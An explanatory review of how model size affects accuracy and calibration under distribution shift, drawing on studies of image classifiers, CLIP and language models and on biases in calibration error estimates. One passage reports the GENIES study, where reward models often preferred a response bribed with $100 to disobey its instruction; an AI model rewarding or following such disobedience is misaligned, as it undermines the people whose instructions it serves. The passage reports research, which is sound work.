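# Model size and performance under distribution shift: measuring accuracy, calibration and cost

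## Size, distribution shift and uncertainty: what is being compared

Developers usually release a machine-learning model in several sizes, from versions that fit on a phone to versions that need a server. Someone choosing between a small one and a large one needs to know which will be more accurate on data unlike its training data, which will better indicate when its answers are wrong, and how much more the large one costs. Since at least 2017, researchers have tested the common assumption that the large model is better on the first two and worse only on cost. They started with image classifiers and later studied language models, and their results have not always agreed.

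Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much accuracy and memory use can vary with size within a current family of language models. The smallest model, E2B, scores 60.0% on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and the largest, 31B, scores 85.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they score 43.4% and 84.3%. At 16-bit precision, E2B's weights take up 4.6 GB of memory and 31B's take up 64 GB. But E2B also roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a far larger model from the year before, scoring lower on MMLU Pro, slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and much higher on a mathematics competition. This may be partly because E2B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes extra computation. Whatever the reason, comparing sizes across generations means little. A useful comparison requires a model family, whose members share an architecture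 and a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

Exam scores leave the matter of warning open, and here there is an argument for the small model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes it with a question in Māori. A model with no Māori at all can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That is a thought experiment, but OpenAI also gives figures for how far accuracy and error can come apart. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. Yet o4-mini gave a wrong answer 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because it declined to answer about half the questions. (Both are "mini" models, from different generations, so this is no test of size.)

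### Parameters, data and compute

A model's parameter count, N, is the number of learned weights in it. "Model size", without further qualification, means parameter count.

A model's parameter count depends on which parameters are included. E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters and 5 billion in total; most of the difference is in per-layer embeddings, which are extra tables of vectors for the entries in its vocabulary. Google DeepMind uses the effective count when it describes E2B as ten times smaller than Gemma 3 27B. On the total count, the factor is about five. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them, its active parameters, for any one piece of text. It is larger than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 by total parameters and smaller by active parameters. Excluding ordinary vocabulary embeddings also changes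 the comparison, because it reduces the count by 30% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and by about 5% for the largest.

Training data size, D, is the amount of data a model processes in training, measured for language models in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense transformer, the standard language-model architecture in which every parameter is used for every token, C is about 6 × N × D. For each token, computing the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to correct the weights, takes about four more.

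In published series the three quantities usually rise together. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of training tokens for each size, and the formula supplies the rest:

| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²² |
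| 12B | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| 27B | 14 trillion | 520 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow 27-fold, data sevenfold and compute 189-fold. (The true compute is higher because all four models were trained partly to match another model's output probabilities, and the formula omits the compute used to run that model.) Data also grew with model size in the previous generation. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. A plot of accuracy against parameter count for either family therefore shows the joint effect of more parameters and more data.

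Developers normally spend a bigger budget on both parameters and data, because extra parameters bring little if the model sees too little data to set them well, and extra data bring less and less to a small model. Some developers fix the ratio of data to parameters. The Icelandic language models in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which run from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, each get 80 tokens per parameter. Data therefore grow in proportion to model size, and compute grows with the square of model size, roughly 7,000-fold over the series. The main collection has only about 9 billion distinct tokens, so the largest model goes through it 8.9 times, while the smallest needs only about a tenth of it.

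Pythia, a suite of language models, is an exception because its 160-million and 410-million-parameter models were both trained on about 300 billion tokens (*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, 2026). The larger model still took about 2.6 times the compute. Training compute depends on the product of parameter count and the number of training tokens, so an experimenter who increases the parameter count can hold either data or compute fixed, but not both. A finding that larger models do better under distribution shift is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether data, compute or both also increased.

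### Covariate, subpopulation and semantic shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of image and text models in several sizes, sorts shifts by what changes.

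Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given a drawing of a dog. For text, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and tested them on CivilComments, a collection of online comments from elsewhere. Calling this covariate shift assumes that a given comment would get the same label in both collections. If the labellers used different standards for "toxic", some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from that difference.

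Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups in the data but keeps the groups the same, as defined in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. A common example is CelebA, a set of face photographs that models classify by hair colour. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the data are 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. About one woman in four is blond, compared with about one man in forty, so a model can do well by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. If it then misclassifies every blond man, its accuracy falls by one percentage point on data with these proportions, but by 25 points on a test set with four equal groups.

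CivilComments is the text example too. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the test divides the comments by eight demographic groups and scores a model on the group where it does worst. The boundary of subpopulation shift is loose. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes, as one of its four basic types, a case where some attribute is missing from the training data, which the *WILDS* definition seems to exclude.

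Semantic shift brings in classes that the training data lacked, as when the dog classifier gets a photograph of a coyote. For text, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected queries for a virtual assistant that supports 150 kinds of request. The assistant should handle "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", but "How are my sports teams doing" matches none of the 150. Ordinary accuracy is meaningless for such inputs because every label the model could choose is wrong. Ideally, the model refuses to choose one, or at least has low confidence in its choice.

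All of these definitions need a reference point, and most current models have two, because they are pretrained on a huge general collection and then fine-tuned on a particular task. Studies of fine-tuned classifiers mostly define shift relative to the fine-tuning data, but a model fine-tuned only on photographs of dogs may have been pretrained on thousands of drawings of dogs. Tran and colleagues raise the possibility that performance depends on similarity to the pretraining data. Their largest image model tended to do worse on tasks such as aerial images and tissue slides, which look least like its pretraining images, while its performance showed no clear pattern with the size of the fine-tuning set. If performance does depend on this similarity, comparisons of size are harder to interpret, because in a series where the larger models also get more pretraining data, the same test set may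 be less of a shift for the large model than for the small one.

### Calibration, ranking and unknown classes

A fall in accuracy does less harm if confidence falls with it. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the probability of the class it picks. One can want several different things from that number.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which 80 of 100 predictions should be correct if each has a confidence of 0.8. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so the outcome of a single prediction can't show that its confidence of 0.8 was a mistake.

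Ranking concerns only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, and a third of its answers are wrong. The model is badly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly, so a user who discards every answer below 97% removes all the errors. A hospital needs good ranking if it wants software to handle the clear scans and send the doubtful ones to a doctor.

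The remaining task, open set recognition, is to recognise inputs that fit no known class. A model that classifies known inputs well can still do this poorly. Larson and colleagues found that BERT, an early transformer language model, sorted 96.9% of supported queries correctly but caught only 40.3% of unsupported ones, even with 100 unsupported queries among its training examples. Refusing whenever BERT's confidence fell below a chosen threshold caught 52.3%, and the rest still got a confident answer to some other question.

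Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, about the rate on Wikipedia's talk pages, a model that ignores the text and gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic is perfectly calibrated. It always answers "not toxic" with 90% confidence, and it is right 90% of the time. But it doesn't help a moderator choose which comments to read, so a moderator with time for 100 will find about 10 toxic ones by chance. Suppose a second model gives 100 comments an 80% chance of being toxic and the other 900 about 2%, and 80 of the 100 and 20 of the 900 turn out to be toxic. This model is just as well calibrated, and a moderator who reads its top 100 comments will find 80 toxic ones.

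Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also point out that always predicting the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Under shift, the constant model can lose its calibration too. If it gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic, it is miscalibrated on a forum where 30% of comments are toxic.

### The findings of 2017 and 2019

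The worry that larger models might be worse calibrated goes back to Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer image classifier with a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Because the two networks differ in more than size, Guo and colleagues also varied the number of layers at a fixed width, and the width at a fixed 14 layers. Calibration error grew substantially in both cases, even though classification error tended to fall. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. They did not claim to have shown causation, and they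 tested only on in-distribution data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) and *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) later reported different results for newer image models.

Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers out of distribution, on 80 distorted versions of the test images (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each). Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whatever method they used to improve the confidences. For a plain 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.127 on the median distorted set and above 0.288 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one number fitted on undistorted data, cut these figures to 0.049 and 0.180. Ensembles of ten separately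 trained networks reduced them further, to 0.037 and 0.110, but needed ten times the computation and storage. To check whether the ensembles did better simply because they had more capacity, Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks with twice as many filters per layer. At medium to high levels of distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. This test covered only one increase in size, on a network that is small by today's standards, so it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Temperature scaling can still fail under shift in more recent work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted it on clear satellite images and applied it to cloudy ones, and one model's calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403.

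## Measuring how accuracy under shift changes with size

A fair test of size uses one model family, trained at several sizes on the same data with the same recipe. The experimenter plots each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test set against its accuracy on an out-of-distribution one. Both measurements are needed because larger models are usually more accurate on in-distribution data too. If a larger model gains 8 percentage points in-distribution and 9 under shift, it may just be a better classifier overall, without being especially robust to the shift.

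Keeping the training recipe the same across sizes means giving each size the same search over settings, since a learning rate that suits a small network may be poor for a large one. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) at every size, and chose among the results by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. Choosing by accuracy on the shifted test set would have turned that set into tuning data. Each size also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random starting point can have similar accuracy on in-distribution data but very different accuracy under shift. For a language model, the shifted test should ideally be newer than the training data. Otherwise the pretraining data may include the test questions, and a larger model may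 have memorized more of them.

### The linear trend

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under shift for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on one straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. Accuracy under shift was clearly lower than ordinary accuracy, but could be predicted closely from it.

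When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings on CIFAR-10, the models moved up or down the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift. The same happened when they stopped training early or trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the training set. So a small model trained on plenty of data can have the same accuracy as a larger one trained on less, both in distribution and under shift.

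The lines are this straight only on rescaled axes. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a line drawn on ordinary axes must bend or stop somewhere. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, removes this limit by replacing each accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the distance from 84% to 97.7% is about the same as the distance from 50% to 84%.

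The table gives the fit for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for. ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built to match the original | 0.997 | 1,060 |
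| CIFAR-10 | Original test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to match the original | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
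| iWildCam, from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

On some shifts, accuracy on the original and shifted test sets had only a weak linear relationship. In Camelyon17, models predict whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital that is missing from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A 20-point gap between one small and one large model on Camelyon17 is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of size. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, which changes every pixel independently, also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together,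 R² rose to 0.93.

They had tried that second kind of noise because of a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy whose probit is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), so all that matters is how closely θ points along μ. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. The probit of the new accuracy is α/γ times the old one, plus β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖). In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the extra term nearly vanishes, which leaves

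Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

Every linear classifier then lies close to the same line, however it was trained. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% under shift, and one with 97.7% gets about 92%. The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the spread as well as its scale, as independent pixel noise does. It also fails if the classifier has learned something about Δ from other data, because θ is then no longer independent of the direction of the shift. Real images are much more complicated than this model assumes, and it doesn't explain why accuracies under fog fall on a line and those on Camelyon17 don't.

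### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. On the plot, it is the model's height above the line. The line should be fitted to models trained only on in-distribution data.

In an invented example, the line is "shifted accuracy = ordinary accuracy minus 12 points". A small model scores 76% on ordinary data and 64% under shift, so it falls on the line. A large model scores 84% and 73%, which is 1 point above the 72% that the line predicts. Of the 9 points that the large model gains under shift, 8 are expected from its higher ordinary accuracy and 1 is effective robustness.

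That one point could easily be noise. If the shifted test set has 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around 73% is about 2.8 points either way. With 10,000 images it is about 0.9 points, and the line is also uncertain.

The choice of axes can also change the sign of the result. On probit axes, a line of slope 1 through the small model gives 74.1% accuracy under shift for a model with 84% ordinary accuracy, which puts the large model 1.1 points below the line instead of 1 point above it, as on ordinary axes. Two models aren't enough to show which line is right, so an experimenter needs to fit the line to many models, over a wide range of accuracies, before interpreting small distances from it.

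Pretraining can change how accuracy under shift relates to accuracy on the original test set. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the usual line, but at higher accuracy. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning also followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. If a large model is above the line and was also pretrained on broader data, the data rather than the size may be the reason.

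### Image classifiers of increasing size

The best recent evidence that size helps under shift comes from *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and applied 14 gradual changes, including heavy snow, fog, cartoon style and tattoo style, at five strengths. One of the model families they tested was DeiT-3, a series of vision transformers with roughly 22 million to 630 million parameters. The error measure in the last column adds up how much a model's error rises at each strength and divides the total by the same figure for AlexNet, a 2012 network, so lower is better.

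| DeiT-3 model | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, strongest shift | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Medium | 92% | 78% | 0.76 |
| Base | 91% | 79% | 0.61 |
| Large | 91% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Huge | 92% | 81% | 0.58 |

Accuracy under the strongest shift rises by one point at each step, but Dünkel and colleagues attribute the improvement to better in-distribution accuracy, not to the extra parameters themselves. When they held in-distribution accuracy constant, the correlation between model size and accuracy under shift was −0.358 for DeiT-3.

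This is hard to reconcile with the table. Accuracy on the unshifted pictures barely changes with model size, so it can't predict much of the rise in shifted accuracy from 77% to 81%. Rounding could hide a difference of up to one point in unshifted accuracy between the smallest and largest models. Even at the steepest fitted slope, about 2.5 points of shifted accuracy per point of unshifted accuracy, that difference would account for at most 2.5 of the 4 points. Perhaps the unshifted pictures are too easy to reveal differences between the models, and a harder in-distribution test would predict more of the gain. The benchmark shows that larger DeiT-3 models do better under these shifts, but it doesn't show why.

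On the same benchmark, size helps much less for ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks. Accuracy under the strongest shift is 72% for the 18-layer version and 73% for the 152-layer version, and the 34-layer version scores highest, at 75%. Dünkel and colleagues report that larger ResNets lose less accuracy as the shift grows, which is true on average. But the 152-layer network also starts a point lower, at 89% against 90%, which makes its loss look smaller. Reporting only the drop in accuracy can therefore make a model look robust because it was less accurate to begin with.

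Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from size when they trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers from scratch on three datasets. Their main subject was generative classifiers, which learn what the images of each class look like and pick the class under which a new image is most probable. Ordinary, or discriminative, classifiers such as ResNets learn only to tell the classes apart. The generative classifier did better under shift, but it had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the standard ResNet-50, so they trained the larger ResNets to check whether size explained the advantage.

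Larger networks were no more accurate on Camelyon17 or on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird (water birds on water, land birds on land). On FMoW, accuracy improved from 50 layers to 101 but not beyond that. The ResNet-152 has only a little over twice as many parameters as the ResNet-50, whereas the largest DeiT-3 model has nearly 30 times as many as the smallest, so these experiments don't rule out a benefit from a much larger increase in size.

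The type of shift probably matters too. On Waterbirds, discriminative classifiers got 88.8% right in-distribution but 32.2% in the worst group, which suggests that they had learned to rely on the background. The background predicts the label very well in the training data, so training a bigger network on the same pictures should not by itself reduce that reliance. Snow or a cartoon style mostly makes the useful features harder to see, and a network that has learned more of those features can use the ones that are still visible. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither tested it.

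Li and colleagues also scaled up their generative classifiers, with mixed results. Larger models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in and out of distribution. On Camelyon17, a smaller model did significantly better out of distribution than one 5.5 times its size. They attribute this to overfitting, since the models were trained for many passes over a small training set.

### Separating size from training data

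Researchers can use CLIP models to at least partly separate the effects of size and data. A CLIP model learns from images paired with captions and can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Several groups have trained the same sizes of CLIP on different datasets, and some have trained two sizes on one dataset.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these models on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. The paper reports the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 25%. The table averages these drops over the five severities. The last column shows accuracy on the corrupted images, calculated by multiplying ordinary accuracy by the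 share that remains after the drop.

| CLIP model | Parameters | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Relative drop | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14, MetaCLIP 400M | 428 million | 0.4 billion | 72.3% | 28.9% | 51% |
| L/14, full MetaCLIP | 428 million | 2.5 billion | 74.2% | 24.9% | 56% |
| L/14, DFN-2B | 428 million | 2 billion | 78.9% | 22.0% | 62% |
| L/14, EVA02 | 428 million | 2 billion | 77.4% | 15.4% | 65% |
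| B/16, DFN-2B | 150 million | 2 billion | 74.0% | 33.3% | 49% |
| B/16, EVA02 | 150 million | 2 billion | 72.6% | 26.5% | 53% |

The four L/14 models have the same parameter count, but their accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 51% to 65%. The number of training images can't fully explain this range, because the model trained on DFN-2B, a collection filtered for quality, performs better than the one trained on the larger full MetaCLIP collection. EVA02's lead may not come from its image collection alone, because it is a modified transformer with an extra stage of pretraining.

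With the same training data, the larger model is clearly more accurate. On DFN-2B, going from B/16 to L/14 adds about 5 points of ordinary accuracy and 12 points on corrupted images, and the EVA02 pair gives almost the same gains. But the B/16 models also divide images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, while the L/14 models use 14 by 14, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 pieces for B/16 and 256 for L/14. The larger model therefore processes images in finer detail, which requires further computation, and these figures don't show how much of the 12-point gain comes from the finer detail.

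We can also compare models of different sizes with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images. The B/16 model trained on DFN-2B scores 74.0% on these images and the L/14 model trained on full MetaCLIP scores 74.2%, but the larger model leads by 6 points on corrupted images. The order is reversed for the EVA02 B/16 model, which scores 72.6% on ordinary images, and the L/14 model trained on MetaCLIP 400M, which scores 72.3%. The EVA02 model leads by 2 points on corrupted images, with about a third of the parameters. So a buyer who can't test under shift would learn little from parameter count without knowing what each model was trained on.

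### Loss-to-loss scaling in language models

For language models, researchers often compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. It falls smoothly as a model improves, even on tests where the model's accuracy is still at chance. Loss-to-loss scaling is the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another, the counterpart of the accuracy line for image classifiers.

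Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted these relations to more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They used a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x is the loss on general text, and L_y is the loss on a test, counting only the tokens of the correct answer. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that a model trained on the given data could reach, and K and κ set the slope and bend of the curve. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

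Changing the pretraining data moved the curve much more than changing the model's size did. The area between the old and new curves was 0.22 for data and 0.02 for size. Changing the architecture from a transformer to Mamba, a quite different design, also gave an area of 0.02.

It would be easy to read this as a finding that size doesn't help under shift, which would be wrong. A larger model normally has a lower loss on general text, which puts it further down the curve, where the test loss is lower too. The finding is only that it gets there along the same curve. Some of the losses that Mayilvahanan and colleagues report for Llama-style transformers, each after about 8 billion tokens of training, show both effects:

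| Pretraining data | Parameters | Average loss on general text | Average loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 365 million | 3.67 | 4.36 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 417 million | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 365 million | 3.67 | 4.92 |
| C4 | 417 million | 3.58 | 4.78 |

With either dataset, the larger model has a lower loss on general text and on the tests. But the two 417-million-parameter models have the same loss on general text, 3.58, and their test losses differ by 0.74. The gain from size within each dataset is 0.32 or less. (The size difference here is only 14%, so this isn't a fair contest between size and data. It does show that equal losses on general text needn't mean equal losses on the tests.)

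Training for longer on the same data mixture also moves a model along its curve. In the Gemma families, larger models are trained on more tokens. The extra tokens alone should therefore not change the curve, but using a different mixture for the larger models could.

For the size comparison, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models that mostly had between 59 million and 420 million parameters. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently and cite earlier work on GPT models that supports this, but current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. They also had no matched pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. Their tests are exam and common-sense questions, which differ from web text in format and difficulty as well as source.

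### Shifts in the task

A language model's task can also shift. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this, tested reward models, which are classifiers that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. The study fine-tuned LLaMA models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, for 69 pairs in all.

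Some of these shifts were extreme, and others tested for a specific failure. In one extreme shift, the 30-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on Python programming problems and then judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. In one test for a specific failure, the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey the instruction, and the reward model often preferred the disobedient response. Accuracy rose with model size on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the tests for specific failures.

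This resembles the contrast between corrupted images and Waterbirds. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the one that sounds most like typical internet text, so a model can do well by learning to prefer either quality. The probing tests use cases where the two qualities favour different responses. Clymer and colleagues compared each reward model with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable under the original language model, and found that the larger reward models shared more of their mistakes with this rule. The largest of these models is small and old by current standards, so the measurement is mostly of historical interest. The result is still useful for designing tests, because an experimenter who had used only the extreme shifts would have concluded that larger models generalise better.

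Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, approach the question through theory. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each task in their analysis is a linear regression with its own hidden coefficients, d of them, and the prompt gives N noisy examples. The shift alters the distribution of the coefficients, so unlike covariate shift it changes the right answer for a given input. Its strength, ρ, is roughly how far one would have to move the tasks, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. For the worst shift of strength ρ, they prove that

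error ≤ error without the shift + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N.

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the dimension of each attention head, meaning the length of the vectors it uses to compare tokens. If the term with m dominates, the shift that a model can tolerate for a given loss of performance grows with the square root of m, so a model with heads four times as wide can tolerate twice the shift. The term with ρ² doesn't contain m, so under a strong shift wider heads improve the guarantee less, and the prompt must contain more examples.

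In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They describe the results as qualitatively consistent with the theory, provided that the model is capable of in-context learning.

The proof covers a single layer of linear attention, without the feed-forward layers that hold many of a real transformer's parameters, and it assumes that the tasks follow a bell-shaped distribution. It gives an upper limit on the error, so a model with a worse guarantee may still perform as well. Head dimension is also a poor stand-in for model size. A developer can double a model's parameter count by adding layers without changing the head dimension m, and the theorem guarantees no improvement in that case.

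## Choosing calibration measures that are fair to models of different accuracy

The larger models in a family are usually more accurate, and most measures of calibration change with accuracy even when calibration stays the same. An experimenter can therefore wrongly conclude that size improves calibration when it has only improved accuracy. In one case below, the conclusion depended on how finely the researchers grouped the predictions.

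### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total.

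Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its average confidence is 0.95, and it gets 54 right (90%). In the other 40 its average confidence is 0.65, and it gets 22 right (55%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

If the model gets 30 of those 40 right instead, it is underconfident by 0.10 in the lower bin, and the ECE is still 0.07. But using too few bins can hide miscalibration. With a single bin for all 100 predictions, average confidence is 0.83, accuracy is 0.84, and the ECE is only 0.01, because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

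Too many bins create it. The accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of predictions, and the absolute value turns every chance deviation, up or down, into a positive gap. If a perfectly calibrated model is right with probability p in a bin of n predictions, its measured accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The average gap is about 0.8 times that. With 100 predictions in the bin:

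| Confidence and true accuracy | Standard deviation of measured accuracy | Average apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.024 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one looks better calibrated by 0.016. With 10,000 predictions in the bin, the apparent calibration gaps shrink to 0.004 and 0.0024.

Shifted test sets make this worse, because models are less accurate on them and they are often smaller. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. This gave 400 predictions per bin on their 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 75 on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs selected to be hard for a ResNet-50. A perfectly calibrated bin with 50% accuracy would show an average gap of 0.020 on the first set and 0.046 on the second. So some of the apparent loss of calibration under shift can be noise.

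For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, Minderer and colleagues derived the bias exactly. In each bin, noise inflates the squared gap by

[α(1−α)(1−2δ) + v] / n_b,

where α is the accuracy in the bin, v is the variance of the confidences, and δ is how much higher the average confidence is for right answers than for wrong ones. (Their lemma prints 1−δ, but the derivation gives 1−2δ.) The term α(1−α) is largest at 50% accuracy, and a model that separates right from wrong answers within a bin gets a further reduction.

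They also showed that this bias can reverse a conclusion. They compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, that differed in size and in the amount and length of pretraining. ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error, but the sign of the slope depended on the number of bins. More bins add more noise, especially for less accurate models, so a large number of bins favours the more accurate ones. Anyone who used only one number of bins would have seen a clear trend but not that its direction depended on that choice.

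In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration they knew. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width. Accurate classifiers give most of their predictions high confidence, so the lower equal-width bins are nearly empty.

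*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives a correction that estimates the average gap that noise creates in each bin and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues proposed another method, which keeps adding equal-sized bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In their simulations, the subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and the adaptive bins for more realistic ones. They also used ECE to choose among three ways of recalibrating each of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method for three of the ten with ordinary ECE, and for seven with the adaptive version.

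### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood, NLL, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Here p_ik is the probability of class k for example i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Some definitions, including the one Ovadia and colleagues use, also divide by the number of classes, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

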